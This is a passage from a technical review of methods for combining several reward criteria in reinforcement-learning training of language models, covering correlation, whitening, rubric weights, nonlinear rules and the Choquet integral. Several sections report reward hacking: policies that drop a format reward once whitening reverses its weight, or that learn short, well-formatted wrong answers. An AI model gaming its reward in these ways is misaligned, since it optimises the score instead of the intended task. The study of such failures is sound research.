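With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and a correlation of 0.6 between them, the covariances with the combined reward are 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for accuracy and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for clarity. The 2 to 1 ratio between the weights becomes a ratio of about 1.2 to 1 between the covariances.

These covariances affect how fast each score improves. If a training step raised each output's probability in proportion to $T$, the average score on each criterion would rise in proportion to its covariance with $T$. Clarity would therefore improve almost as fast as accuracy, but mostly because accurate answers tend to be clear. Between two equally accurate answers, an extra standard deviation of clarity still adds 0.5 to the reward, which is clarity's declared weight.

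Correlation also changes the size of GRPO's updates, without affecting the relative weights. In the example, $T$ has a variance of 1.25 when the criteria are uncorrelated and 1.85 when they correlate at 0.6. GRPO divides by the square root of the variance, so the same difference in total reward produces an advantage about 18% smaller when the criteria are correlated. *CorrGRPO* makes this adjustment less dependent on the scale of each reward. It divides the same sum by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself.

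On its largest coding model, *CorrGRPO* raised the average pass rate to 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO. Correlation may not explain the gain. The new denominator ignores the spread of the rewards, so a prompt whose answers barely differ no longer produces a full-sized update. The main coding comparison doesn't include a method that makes only that change, and the effect of the change may vary by task. When Liu and colleagues removed the standard deviation from GRPO on tool calling, their model never learned the required format.

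### Three meanings of a weight

Whether the ratio of 1.2 to 1 is a distortion depends on what the team meant by its weights. If they are exchange rates between raw rewards, they don't need correcting for correlation. As the two batches of invented answers showed, the average of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each score, so a policy that maximises it also maximises the objective the team declared. Weights from swing weighting are exchange rates of this kind, because raters judge an improvement on one criterion with the others held fixed. Regression weights are too. Adjusting either kind for correlation would move the weights away from the exchange rates the team measured.

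Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, accept this argument for raw rewards but interpret the weights differently. They think a designer who gives length a weight of 0.3 doesn't want length's influence to grow just because longer outputs also happen to be more accurate. In their view, the weights should apply to the part of each criterion that it doesn't share with the others.

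Whitening does that by converting correlated scores into uncorrelated ones of equal variance. Many transformations can do this. Olaleye and colleagues use zero-phase component analysis (ZCA), which keeps each new score as close as possible to the original. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations and $z$ the list of normalised scores, the whitened scores are $\Sigma^{-1/2}z$. With two criteria that correlate at 0.6, this gives

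$$\tilde z_1=1.19z_1-0.40z_2,\qquad \tilde z_2=1.19z_2-0.40z_1$$

The whitened accuracy score still has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy. But applying the declared weights to the whitened scores gives $\tilde z_1+0.5\tilde z_2=0.99z_1+0.20z_2$, so one unit of accuracy is now worth five units of clarity instead of the declared two.

A team could also want each criterion's covariance with the total to equal its weight. Olaleye and colleagues mention this option but don't pursue it. The table shows what each meaning implies for declared weights of 1 and 0.5 at a correlation of 0.6.

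| What the declared weights describe | Weight on accuracy | Weight on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate between normalised scores | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weights on the whitened scores | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Covariance of each score with the total | 1.09 | −0.16 |

In the last row, the reward penalises clarity. Accurate answers tend to be clear, so a reward for accuracy alone would already have a covariance of 0.6 with clarity. That exceeds the target of 0.5, and the only way to lower it is to favour the less clear of two equally accurate answers.

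### Whitened weights for rubrics

Allowing for correlation makes more sense when a rubric's criteria serve as evidence about which of two answers people prefer, as in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). If two criteria tend to be wrong in the same cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent criteria.

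Recursive Rubric Decomposition first builds a rubric by having a language model propose criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's or that overlap with existing criteria, and it stops after 15 rejections. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.

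The weights come from a bound on the probability of choosing the wrong answer. Let $\mu_k$ measure how strongly criterion *k* favours the better answer on average, and let $\Sigma$ now be the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. The bound is lowest when the weights $w$ maximise

$$\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but finding $\mu$ requires human preference labels. Shen and colleagues instead assume that no criterion is known to be more informative than another after whitening. They weight the whitened scores equally, which makes the weights on the original scores proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. They call these whitened uniform weights.

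The table compares these weights with equal weights and with weights chosen by a language model. JudgeBench and PPE measure how often a GPT-4o judge picks the right or preferred answer. BiGGen Bench scores policies after training, and its baseline is the policy before training.

| Test | No rubric or training | Equal | Chosen by a model | Whitened uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
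| PPE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B | 77.9 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| BiGGen Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |

Whitened uniform weights come first in every row, but most of the improvement on JudgeBench comes from the rubric itself. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, so the lead over equal weights is about 12 pairs and the lead over the model's weights is about 3. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports another test, in which the same weighting brought no consistent gain.

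The derivation concerns correlated errors, but Shen and colleagues estimate the correlations from unlabelled scores. Scores also correlate when good answers correctly score high on several criteria, and whitening discounts that agreement along with shared mistakes.

### WAS-PO

Olaleye and colleagues apply whitening inside the training algorithm, where the weights represent a designer's priorities instead of evidence about a preference. Their method, WAS-PO, takes these steps for each batch:

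1. Normalise each reward using its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch.
2. Calculate the correlations between the rewards and add them to a running estimate, which keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the new batch.
3. Compute $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ from this estimate, with a limit that stops it from growing too large when two rewards are nearly identical.
4. Whiten the normalised rewards, apply the declared weights, add the results and normalise the total across the batch.

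The normalised scores $z$ of an output therefore give it an advantage of

$$A^{\text{WAS-PO}}=\text{BN}\!\left(w^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}z\right)$$

The danger is that whitening can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With two rewards whose declared weights are $a>b>0$, the weight that WAS-PO puts on the second normalised reward is

$$v_2=\tfrac12\left[\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}-\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right]$$

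The second fraction grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Nearly identical rewards seldom differ, and whitening magnifies the few differences until they vary as much as everything the rewards share. Setting $v_2$ below zero and rearranging gives the condition for a reversal:

$$\rho>\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The correlation threshold is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. Equal weights never cause a reversal with two rewards. Above the threshold, the policy gets a higher reward for doing worse on the second criterion if its score on the first stays the same.

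Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling, with rewards for accuracy (weight 1), format (0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2). An output that scored 0 for accuracy received none of the other rewards, and this rule produced much of the correlation among the rewards. In the table, training reward is the weighted sum averaged over all 500 steps, so it is comparable only within a row. Held-out accuracy is measured on prompts that the model didn't see in training.

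| Rewards used | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GRPO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| First three | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| All four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all seven runs. Held-out accuracy didn't improve. With four rewards, held-out accuracy was about 0.03 lower, though that comparison used only two runs per method.

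The higher training reward is only weak evidence that whitening helps, because WAS-PO differs from GDPO in two ways. It adds whitening, and it normalises across the batch instead of within each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues tested batch normalisation without whitening only on two rewards, in three runs. That version scored 0.965, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO on the same random seeds, which suggests that the change in normalisation caused WAS-PO's deficit there. No such control exists for three or four rewards, where WAS-PO did better.

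Applying the designer's weights more faithfully doesn't explain the gain either. At the average correlations in the three-reward runs, the whitened weight on length was −0.15, even though the training reward counts length positively. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that whitening may have shifted emphasis towards accuracy, which unlocks all the other rewards. Another of their explanations is that when all four answers to a prompt earn the format reward, GDPO magnifies small differences in length until they have the same spread as any other reward.

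### A format reward that whitening reversed

The reversal occurred in the runs on school mathematics problems. The same model earned a reward with weight 1 for a correct answer and another with weight 0.3 if the correct answer was also in a requested format. Most correct answers already had the right format, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 after 10 steps, far above the threshold of 0.55. At that correlation, whitening changes the weights from 1 and 0.3 to 2.94 and −2.01.

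The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 over three runs, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.68 to 0.81. The policy could drop the format without losing the accuracy reward because the answer checker accepted the last number in the response if it found no formatted answer. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

As fewer answers used the format, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50, low enough that whitening would no longer have reversed the reward. But the running estimate still relied mostly on earlier batches. It started at 0.98 and couldn't have dropped below 0.55 before step 58 unless the new batches had negative correlations. By step 50, the format reward had already fallen to 0.28.

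A strong correlation doesn't always do this much damage. In the three- and four-reward runs, the estimated correlation between format and length at times reached 1.00, but neither reward collapsed. Outputs that earned any length reward scored between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy had little to gain by lowering the length reward.

All these results come from one small model trained on batches of 32 outputs, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't test learned reward models. They warn that the reward with the smaller weight in a correlated pair could be a safety reward, and they advise against whitening a safety reward unless its final weight can't become negative. A team could set negative weights to zero, but Olaleye and colleagues haven't tested that remedy.

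### Merging instead of whitening

When two scores measure the same quality, it gets double weight, as described earlier, and this is a problem whatever the weights mean. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a case where a worse response wins under equal weights because it repeatedly earns credit for the same recommendation under overlapping criteria. Whitening only partly corrects this. For example, suppose two of three standardised criteria correlate at 0.9 because they both measure accuracy, while the third measures clarity and is uncorrelated with them.

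| Method | Share of the reward's variance from the two accuracy scores |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 79% |
| Whitened uniform weights | 67% |
| Merge the accuracy scores, then weight accuracy and clarity equally | 50% |

Whitened uniform weights give the two accuracy scores two thirds of the variance, however correlated they are, because whitening treats them as separate criteria. Averaging the two scores gives accuracy the influence of one criterion and makes its measurement less noisy. Olaleye and colleagues likewise recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

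A high correlation isn't enough to show that two scores are duplicates, though. In the mathematics runs, correctness and format correlated at 0.98, but correct answers in the wrong format are easy to write, and the policy soon wrote many. Before merging two scores, a team should try to produce outputs that are good on one and bad on the other. If it succeeds, people can judge those outputs to show whether the difference matters to them.

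## Combination rules that let criteria interact

A weighted sum gives the same reward for an extra point of clarity whether or not the answer is accurate. It can also make it impossible for a balanced answer to rank first, whatever the weights. Suppose a policy can produce answers that score (1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.1, 1) on accuracy and clarity. With equal weights, the lopsided answers average 0.55 and the balanced one 0.5. Shifting weight towards either criterion raises the average of the answer that excels on it and leaves the balanced answer at 0.5. *C-MORAL* (2026), on training a language model to design drug molecules, calls the result implicit sacrifice, where the model maximises one easily improved property and ruins another.

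### The minimum and the geometric mean

The simplest remedy is to use the lowest criterion score as the reward. The geometric mean is a milder version, and both belong to one family:

$$M_p=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here the scores $r_i$ are positive and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. An exponent $p$ of 1 gives the weighted average. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the weighted geometric mean $\prod_i r_i^{w_i}$, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies this kind of rule to language models, with $p$ at most 1. The table uses equal weights to compare two outputs with the same plain average.

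| Rule | Scores (0.9, 0.3) | Scores (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Taking the minimum treats equal scores on different criteria as equally bad, and gives no credit for improving any criterion but the worst. The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If an answer deserves 0.7 on each of ten criteria, and a judge makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum averages about 0.55 and varies nearly twice as much as the mean would. Much of the reward then depends on which criterion the judge happened to underrate.

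With the geometric mean, halving one score cancels doubling another of equal weight. This makes sense only if zero on each scale means worthless, and Bradley–Terry scores have no such zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), on ranking lists of recommended items, creates a zero by rescaling each score within a group of sampled lists, so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. A small positive floor then keeps one bad score from reducing the whole reward to zero.

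The height of that floor can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose accuracy within a group runs only from 0.90 to 0.95, and the answer with 0.90 is also the clearest. After rescaling, its accuracy score is the floor and its clarity score is 1, so its reward is 0.32 with a floor of 0.1 and 0.10 with a floor of 0.01. An answer a fifth of the way up both ranges gets 0.20, so it beats the first answer only with the lower floor, although the first answer is only slightly less accurate.

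*C-MORAL* also considers a smooth minimum, which doesn't need positive scores. One version is

$$R=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives roughly the average of the scores, and a small one gives roughly the minimum. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is 0.56 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.43 if it is 0.2. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the same formula for combining several reward models that estimate one quality. In that setting, a low score from one model suggests that the other models' scores may be too high. That argument doesn't apply to separate criteria, because an answer can be accurate but unclear without anyone being uncertain about either. A team therefore needs another reason for its choice of $\beta$.

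### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024; not the HelpSteer team) derives a rule from a definition instead of picking a curve. An output counts as good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an output is good is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is its score, $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference output's score, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The aim is a policy that behaves like the starting policy $\pi_0$, restricted to outputs that are good on every criterion.

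Training usually includes a penalty of strength $\gamma$ for moving away from $\pi_0$. The policy that does best under reward $u$ and this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\gamma}$$

By Bayes' rule, restricting $\pi_0$ to good outputs multiplies each output's probability by the chance that it is good. If $\gamma$ is 1, the two expressions match when $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. If the judgements on different criteria are independent, the chance of passing all of them is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

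$$u=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so training on that sum treats them alike. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies the balanced answer's probability under the starting policy by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the other answer's, because 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99. The transformation also reduces the benefit of improving a score that is already high. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance on one criterion multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10 with raw scores but by only 1.01 with transformed ones.

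How much each criterion affects the reward now depends on the answer. A small increase in $r_i$ raises the reward at a rate of one minus the probability that the answer is already good on that criterion. If the probabilities are 90% for accuracy and 60% for clarity, a small increase in the clarity score raises the reward four times as much as the same increase in the accuracy score.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which contain about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. They trained a small reward model for each criterion and then trained a policy on the combined reward. A reply won if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the starting model. It also won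 more often when, instead of training a policy, they sampled up to 191 replies and kept the one with the highest reward. Replies chosen this way stay close to what the starting model writes, so Wang and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to better balance between the two criteria, rather than to less exploitation of the reward models' errors.

The comparison somewhat favours the method, because it tests whether replies beat a reference on both criteria, which is almost exactly what the transformed reward measures. The rule has no weights, but the reference levels also affect how much each criterion counts. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the median of the starting model's replies when choosing among samples, and raised it to the 75th percentile for training to put more emphasis on helpfulness.

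Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result with a single reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. Training on raw scores ended in collapse, with a win rate of 0.1%. The log-sigmoid version reached 47.6%, slightly worse than no training, and its win rate fell as training went on. It beat the starting model on MT-Bench, though, by 4.82 to 4.56. Their own method, which uses the probability $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$ as the reward instead of its logarithm, reached a win rate of 70.8%.

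Adding up such probabilities would be a poor replacement for the log-sigmoid sum when there are several criteria. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of passing each of two criteria, and another has chances of 1% and 55%. The probabilities sum to 0.20 and 0.56, so the second answer scores much higher even though it will almost certainly fail one criterion. The log-sigmoid sum ranks the first answer higher because its chance of passing both is 1%, against 0.55% for the second. Fu and colleagues didn't test several criteria, so it remains open whether a rule can be as stable as the probabilities and still favor balanced answers as the log-sigmoid sum does.

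### Does the sum mean "good on every criterion"?

That reading depends on independence. If an output satisfies two criteria with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the two judgements have correlation $\rho$, the probability that it satisfies both is

$$P(\text{both})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both probabilities are 0.8, the joint probability is 0.64 for independent judgements, 0.72 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.8 for perfectly correlated ones. The log-sigmoid sum uses 0.64 in all three cases, because adding the logs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

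Wang and colleagues assume only that judgements of the different criteria are independent for a given prompt and output. Scores can still be correlated across outputs. Accurate answers can be clearer on average, for example, and in their own experiment helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated across the starting model's replies. A halo effect does violate the assumption. If some raters like a particular answer and approve of everything about it, while others dislike it and approve of nothing, then approvals on different criteria are correlated for that one answer.

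Wrongly assuming that raters' judgements on two criteria are independent can change how answers rank, which an error that raised every answer's probability by the same factor would not do. Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8 of meeting the two criteria, and another has 0.9 and 0.72. Under independence, the second is slightly more likely to meet both, at 0.648 against 0.640. At a correlation of 0.5, the first is slightly more likely to, at 0.720 against 0.715. If the judgements overlap as much as possible, the joint probability equals the lower of the two probabilities, and the first answer scores higher, at 0.80 against 0.72. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore correct when the judgements are independent, and taking their minimum is correct when they overlap as much as possible.

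Duplicate criteria overlap almost perfectly, and multiplying their probabilities can change which answer ranks higher. An answer with probabilities of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity scores 0.72, which beats the 0.675 of an answer with 0.9 and 0.75. If the rubric lists accuracy twice, the scores become 0.576 and 0.608, and the second answer ranks higher.

Calibrating each criterion separately can't show whether the same people tend to approve on both. Anthropic's data can't show this either, because the labels for the two criteria come from separate datasets. To test it with fairly little effort, the team can ask a few dozen people to judge the same output on both criteria, then compare the share who approve on both with the product of the separate shares. The team also has to decide whether it wants the overlap. If the overlap is a halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion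 raises the rating on the other, a higher joint approval rate doesn't make the answer any better.

### Utility-inspired transformations

Economists often assume that the first piece of bread is worth far more than the tenth. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply this idea to rewards. They transform a criterion score $r$ around a threshold $\tau$, the lowest satisfactory level:

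$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & r>\tau\\[2ex] \beta\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ controls how fast additional points above the threshold lose value, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each point below it. When $\gamma$ is 1, the upper part becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. The Inada conditions, which include an infinite marginal value when one has nothing, inspired the transformation. The lower part is a straight line, however, so the penalty per point does not grow as the score falls.

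The experiment used the same Anthropic data and a 2-billion-parameter model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score, with a threshold of 0, a penalty of 2 and a logarithm above the threshold, then added the untransformed helpfulness score. Suppose one reply scores −2 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 1 on both. Their plain sums are equal, but their transformed totals are 0 and 1.69, so the second reply ranks higher. Greater helpfulness can still compensate for low harmlessness, since raising the first reply's helpfulness to 6 gives it a total of 2.

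A larger language model compared the policy trained with the transformation to one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the first policy won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The 2026 workshop version by Maura-Rivero and colleagues includes ties, and there the first policy won about 34% of the harmlessness comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%. The table shows what happened when they removed one part of the transformation.

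| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Only the double penalty | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| Only the saturation | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the double penalty. Adding saturation to it improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness by about as much. The last row is odd because saturation alone produced a very evasive model, even though it never rewards a gain in harmlessness more than the plain sum does. Differences between training runs may partly explain this. The baseline was also weaker than the one Wang and colleagues used, because it weighted both criteria equally, without tuning. A plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have done as well.

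The two groups disagree about whether one threshold should apply to all prompts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues choose a single threshold by experiment and call this more principled and scalable than a reference that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that using a fixed reference of 0 for all prompts made training on helpfulness worse than using raw scores. Theory also supports their position, because Bradley–Terry comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't establish whether a score of 0 means the same thing on two prompts.

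### What curved scores can't represent

Like the multiplicative utility rule, the geometric mean, the smooth minimum and both transformations rank outputs by a sum of curved criterion scores. The transformations do this directly, and the geometric mean becomes a sum after taking logarithms. The trade-off between accuracy and clarity can therefore depend on how accurate and clear the answer already is, but not on a third criterion. None of these rules can reproduce the student rankings in Labreuche's example, where the trade-off between statistics and languages reverses depending on the mathematics mark.

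This limitation makes calibration easier, because the team needs only one curve per criterion. But as with the multiplicative rule, the team can't get these curves from tests of single criteria.

### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of criteria instead of only to single ones. Let $\mu(A)$ be the weight of group $A$, with weight 0 for no criteria, weight 1 for all of them, and no group weighing less than any smaller group inside it. Sort an output's scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, with $x_{(0)}=0$. Then

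$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{(i)}-x_{(i-1)}\big)\,\mu(A_{(i)})$$

where $A_{(i)}$ is the group of criteria that score at least $x_{(i)}$.

Suppose accuracy and clarity each have weight 0.3 alone and weight 1 together, and an output scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on clarity. Both scores reach 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the reward. Accuracy exceeds that level by 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The reward is 0.48, compared with 0.6 for an output that scores 0.6 on both. If each criterion had weight 0.7 alone, they would partly substitute for each other, and the uneven output would get the higher reward, 0.72. If the single weights add up to 1, the rule is an ordinary weighted average.

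With $n$ criteria, the full version has $2^n-2$ weights to find. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) considers that almost impossible even for fairly small sets, and uses a version with interactions only between pairs, which has $n+n(n-1)/2$ parameters. For ten criteria, that reduces 1,022 parameters to 55. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, write the pairwise version as

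$$R=\sum_j a_jx_j+\sum_{j<l}\big[b_{jl}\min(x_j,x_l)+c_{jl}\max(x_j,x_l)\big]$$

with coefficients that are never negative and add up to 1. A minimum term means that two criteria need each other, and a maximum term means that either will do.

This form can reproduce Labreuche's rankings if, for example, the reward is half the minimum of the mathematics and languages scores plus half the maximum of the mathematics and statistics scores. When both students have 16 in mathematics, the one with 11 in statistics and 9 in languages gets 12.5, and the one with 13 in statistics and 7 in languages gets 11.5. When both have 6 in mathematics, the first gets 8.5 and the second gets 9.5, so the order reverses, as it does in Labreuche's rankings.

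The extra flexibility requires more careful calibration of each criterion. Since the rule sorts scores from different criteria, 0.6 for accuracy has to be as good as 0.6 for clarity. With the single weights of 0.3, an answer with 0.6 on both criteria beats one with 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity (0.60 against 0.59). Adding 0.2 to every clarity score makes the second answer win by 0.73 to 0.66, though it wouldn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum. Expressing scores in standard deviations or just-noticeable differences doesn't guarantee that equal scores on different criteria are equally good.

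Fitting is fairly easy if the criterion scores are already fixed, because the reward is then linear in the group weights and each human preference between two outputs gives one linear constraint on them. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) contrasts this with learning the weights and the criterion scales together, which seems to be computationally very hard. It also proves that no amount of data gives unique weights if the criteria interact too little. Kazmierczak and colleagues write the coefficients in a form that always satisfies the constraints, and then use gradient descent.

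With ten criteria, a single output involves only nine of the 1,022 unknown weights, so the choice of joint tests matters a great deal. For example, if accuracy scores higher than clarity in every test output, the weight of clarity alone never enters the formula, so the ratings contain no information about it.

The Choquet integral doesn't seem to be widely used in reward learning, and there may be no published work that trains a policy on one, although related rules could exist under other names. The nearest uses are in other fields. *Learning to Match for Multi-criteria Document Relevance* (2014) uses it to combine relevance criteria and rank documents. Kazmierczak and colleagues use it to classify images from scores for concepts such as fur or a muzzle, and their method is about as accurate as competing ones. Their interaction terms largely merge correlated concept scores, so this result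 is weak evidence that the integral can represent people's trade-offs.

Under every rule in this section, including this one, improving one criterion while the others stay fixed never lowers the reward. These rules therefore can't match the preferences of the reader who dislikes fluent mistakes, and a team still needs the product term or the redefined clarity criterion described earlier.

### Single outputs or averages

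With a weighted sum, a team gets the same result whether it combines each output's scores and then averages across outputs, or averages each criterion first and then combines the averages. With any non-linear rule, the order matters. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give an example with two objectives and the rule $u=x_1^2+x_2^2$.

| Option | Possible results | Rule applied to the averages | Rule applied to each result, then averaged |
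|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) or (2, 3), equally likely | 18 | 19 |
| Second | (1, 3) with probability 0.9, (10, 2) with probability 0.1 | 12.02 | 19.4 |

Averaging the scores on each criterion before applying the combination rule is better if the rule is meant for averages. If the rule is meant for individual results, it is better to apply it to each result and then average. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call these approaches scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns, respectively. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a power plant. A yearly limit on emissions applies to the total, so a good day can offset a bad one, whereas a fine for every day above a limit applies to each day separately.

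Rules that favour balance can rank policies in opposite orders depending on whether they are applied to each output or to average scores. Suppose the rule is the minimum and the possible answers are the three from the start of this section. A policy that alternates between (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) averages 0.55 on each criterion, so the minimum of its averages is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for a policy that always gives the balanced answer. But each answer it gives has a minimum of 0.1. A user who receives an accurate but unreadable answer isn't helped when another user receives a readable but inaccurate one, so for most assistants the rule should apply to each output, as it does in standard GRPO training. A team that instead applies the rule to average evaluation scores will overrate policies that alternate in this way.

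Longer tasks also require choosing the timescale over which the combination rule applies. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that the rule can also apply to each step within a task, and that one problem can need several timescales at once. Their example is a work schedule with toxic substances, where a single large dose, a month's total and a long-run average can each do harm in a different way. They argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time.

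When averages are the right target, a team can approximate the rule with a weighted sum whose weights change during training. For an equally weighted geometric mean, each criterion's weight in the sum should be inversely proportional to its current average. If accuracy averages 0.2 and format 0.9, a point of accuracy counts 4.5 times as much as a point of format.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use changing weights of this general kind, though they don't derive them from a declared rule. They give more weight to criteria whose averages lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. They developed this method in response to the failure of fixed equal weights on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to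 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9% accuracy across three tests before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. Its format score was 94.4% with fixed weights but only 70.2% with changing ones. Fixed weights also gave the higher plain average of the three criteria, 75.4% against 66.8%, and that average is the objective when the weights are equal. Anyone who prefers the model trained with changing weights therefore did not intend to weight the criteria equally.

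## Criteria that must be satisfied together

Some criteria matter only if the answer also meets another one. If a user describes symptoms of a heart attack, good diet tips have some value in an answer that says to call an ambulance and none in an answer that doesn't. This is an extreme interaction, and it works in one direction only, since the ambulance advice is just as valuable without the tips. Taking the minimum of the scores doesn't capture this one-way dependence, because it lowers the reward as much for missing tips as for missing ambulance advice.

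### Separate verdicts or one score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward for GRPO. In the explicit method, a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Criteria labeled essential, important, optional and pitfall have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and an answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. In the implicit method, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

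Under their instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is "invalid", but the weighted sum doesn't enforce this. In one example, the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and the recommended dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that misses only the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, although the dose is what the user asked for. An answer that gives only the formula and the dose scores 0.38.

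A judge giving a single score could fail an answer for the missing dose, but doesn't have to. Gunjal and colleagues only tell the judge to consider the criteria together and to mark down answers that violate several. This implicit method still did best overall in their medical and scientific tests. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, and leave the choice to practitioners.

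Keeping only the essential criteria doesn't solve the problem. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 34.9% when trained on essential criteria alone, 37.2% when trained on all the criteria with importance labels, and 38.8% when trained on all the criteria without the labels. The labels therefore don't seem to have helped.

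### Gates and vetoes

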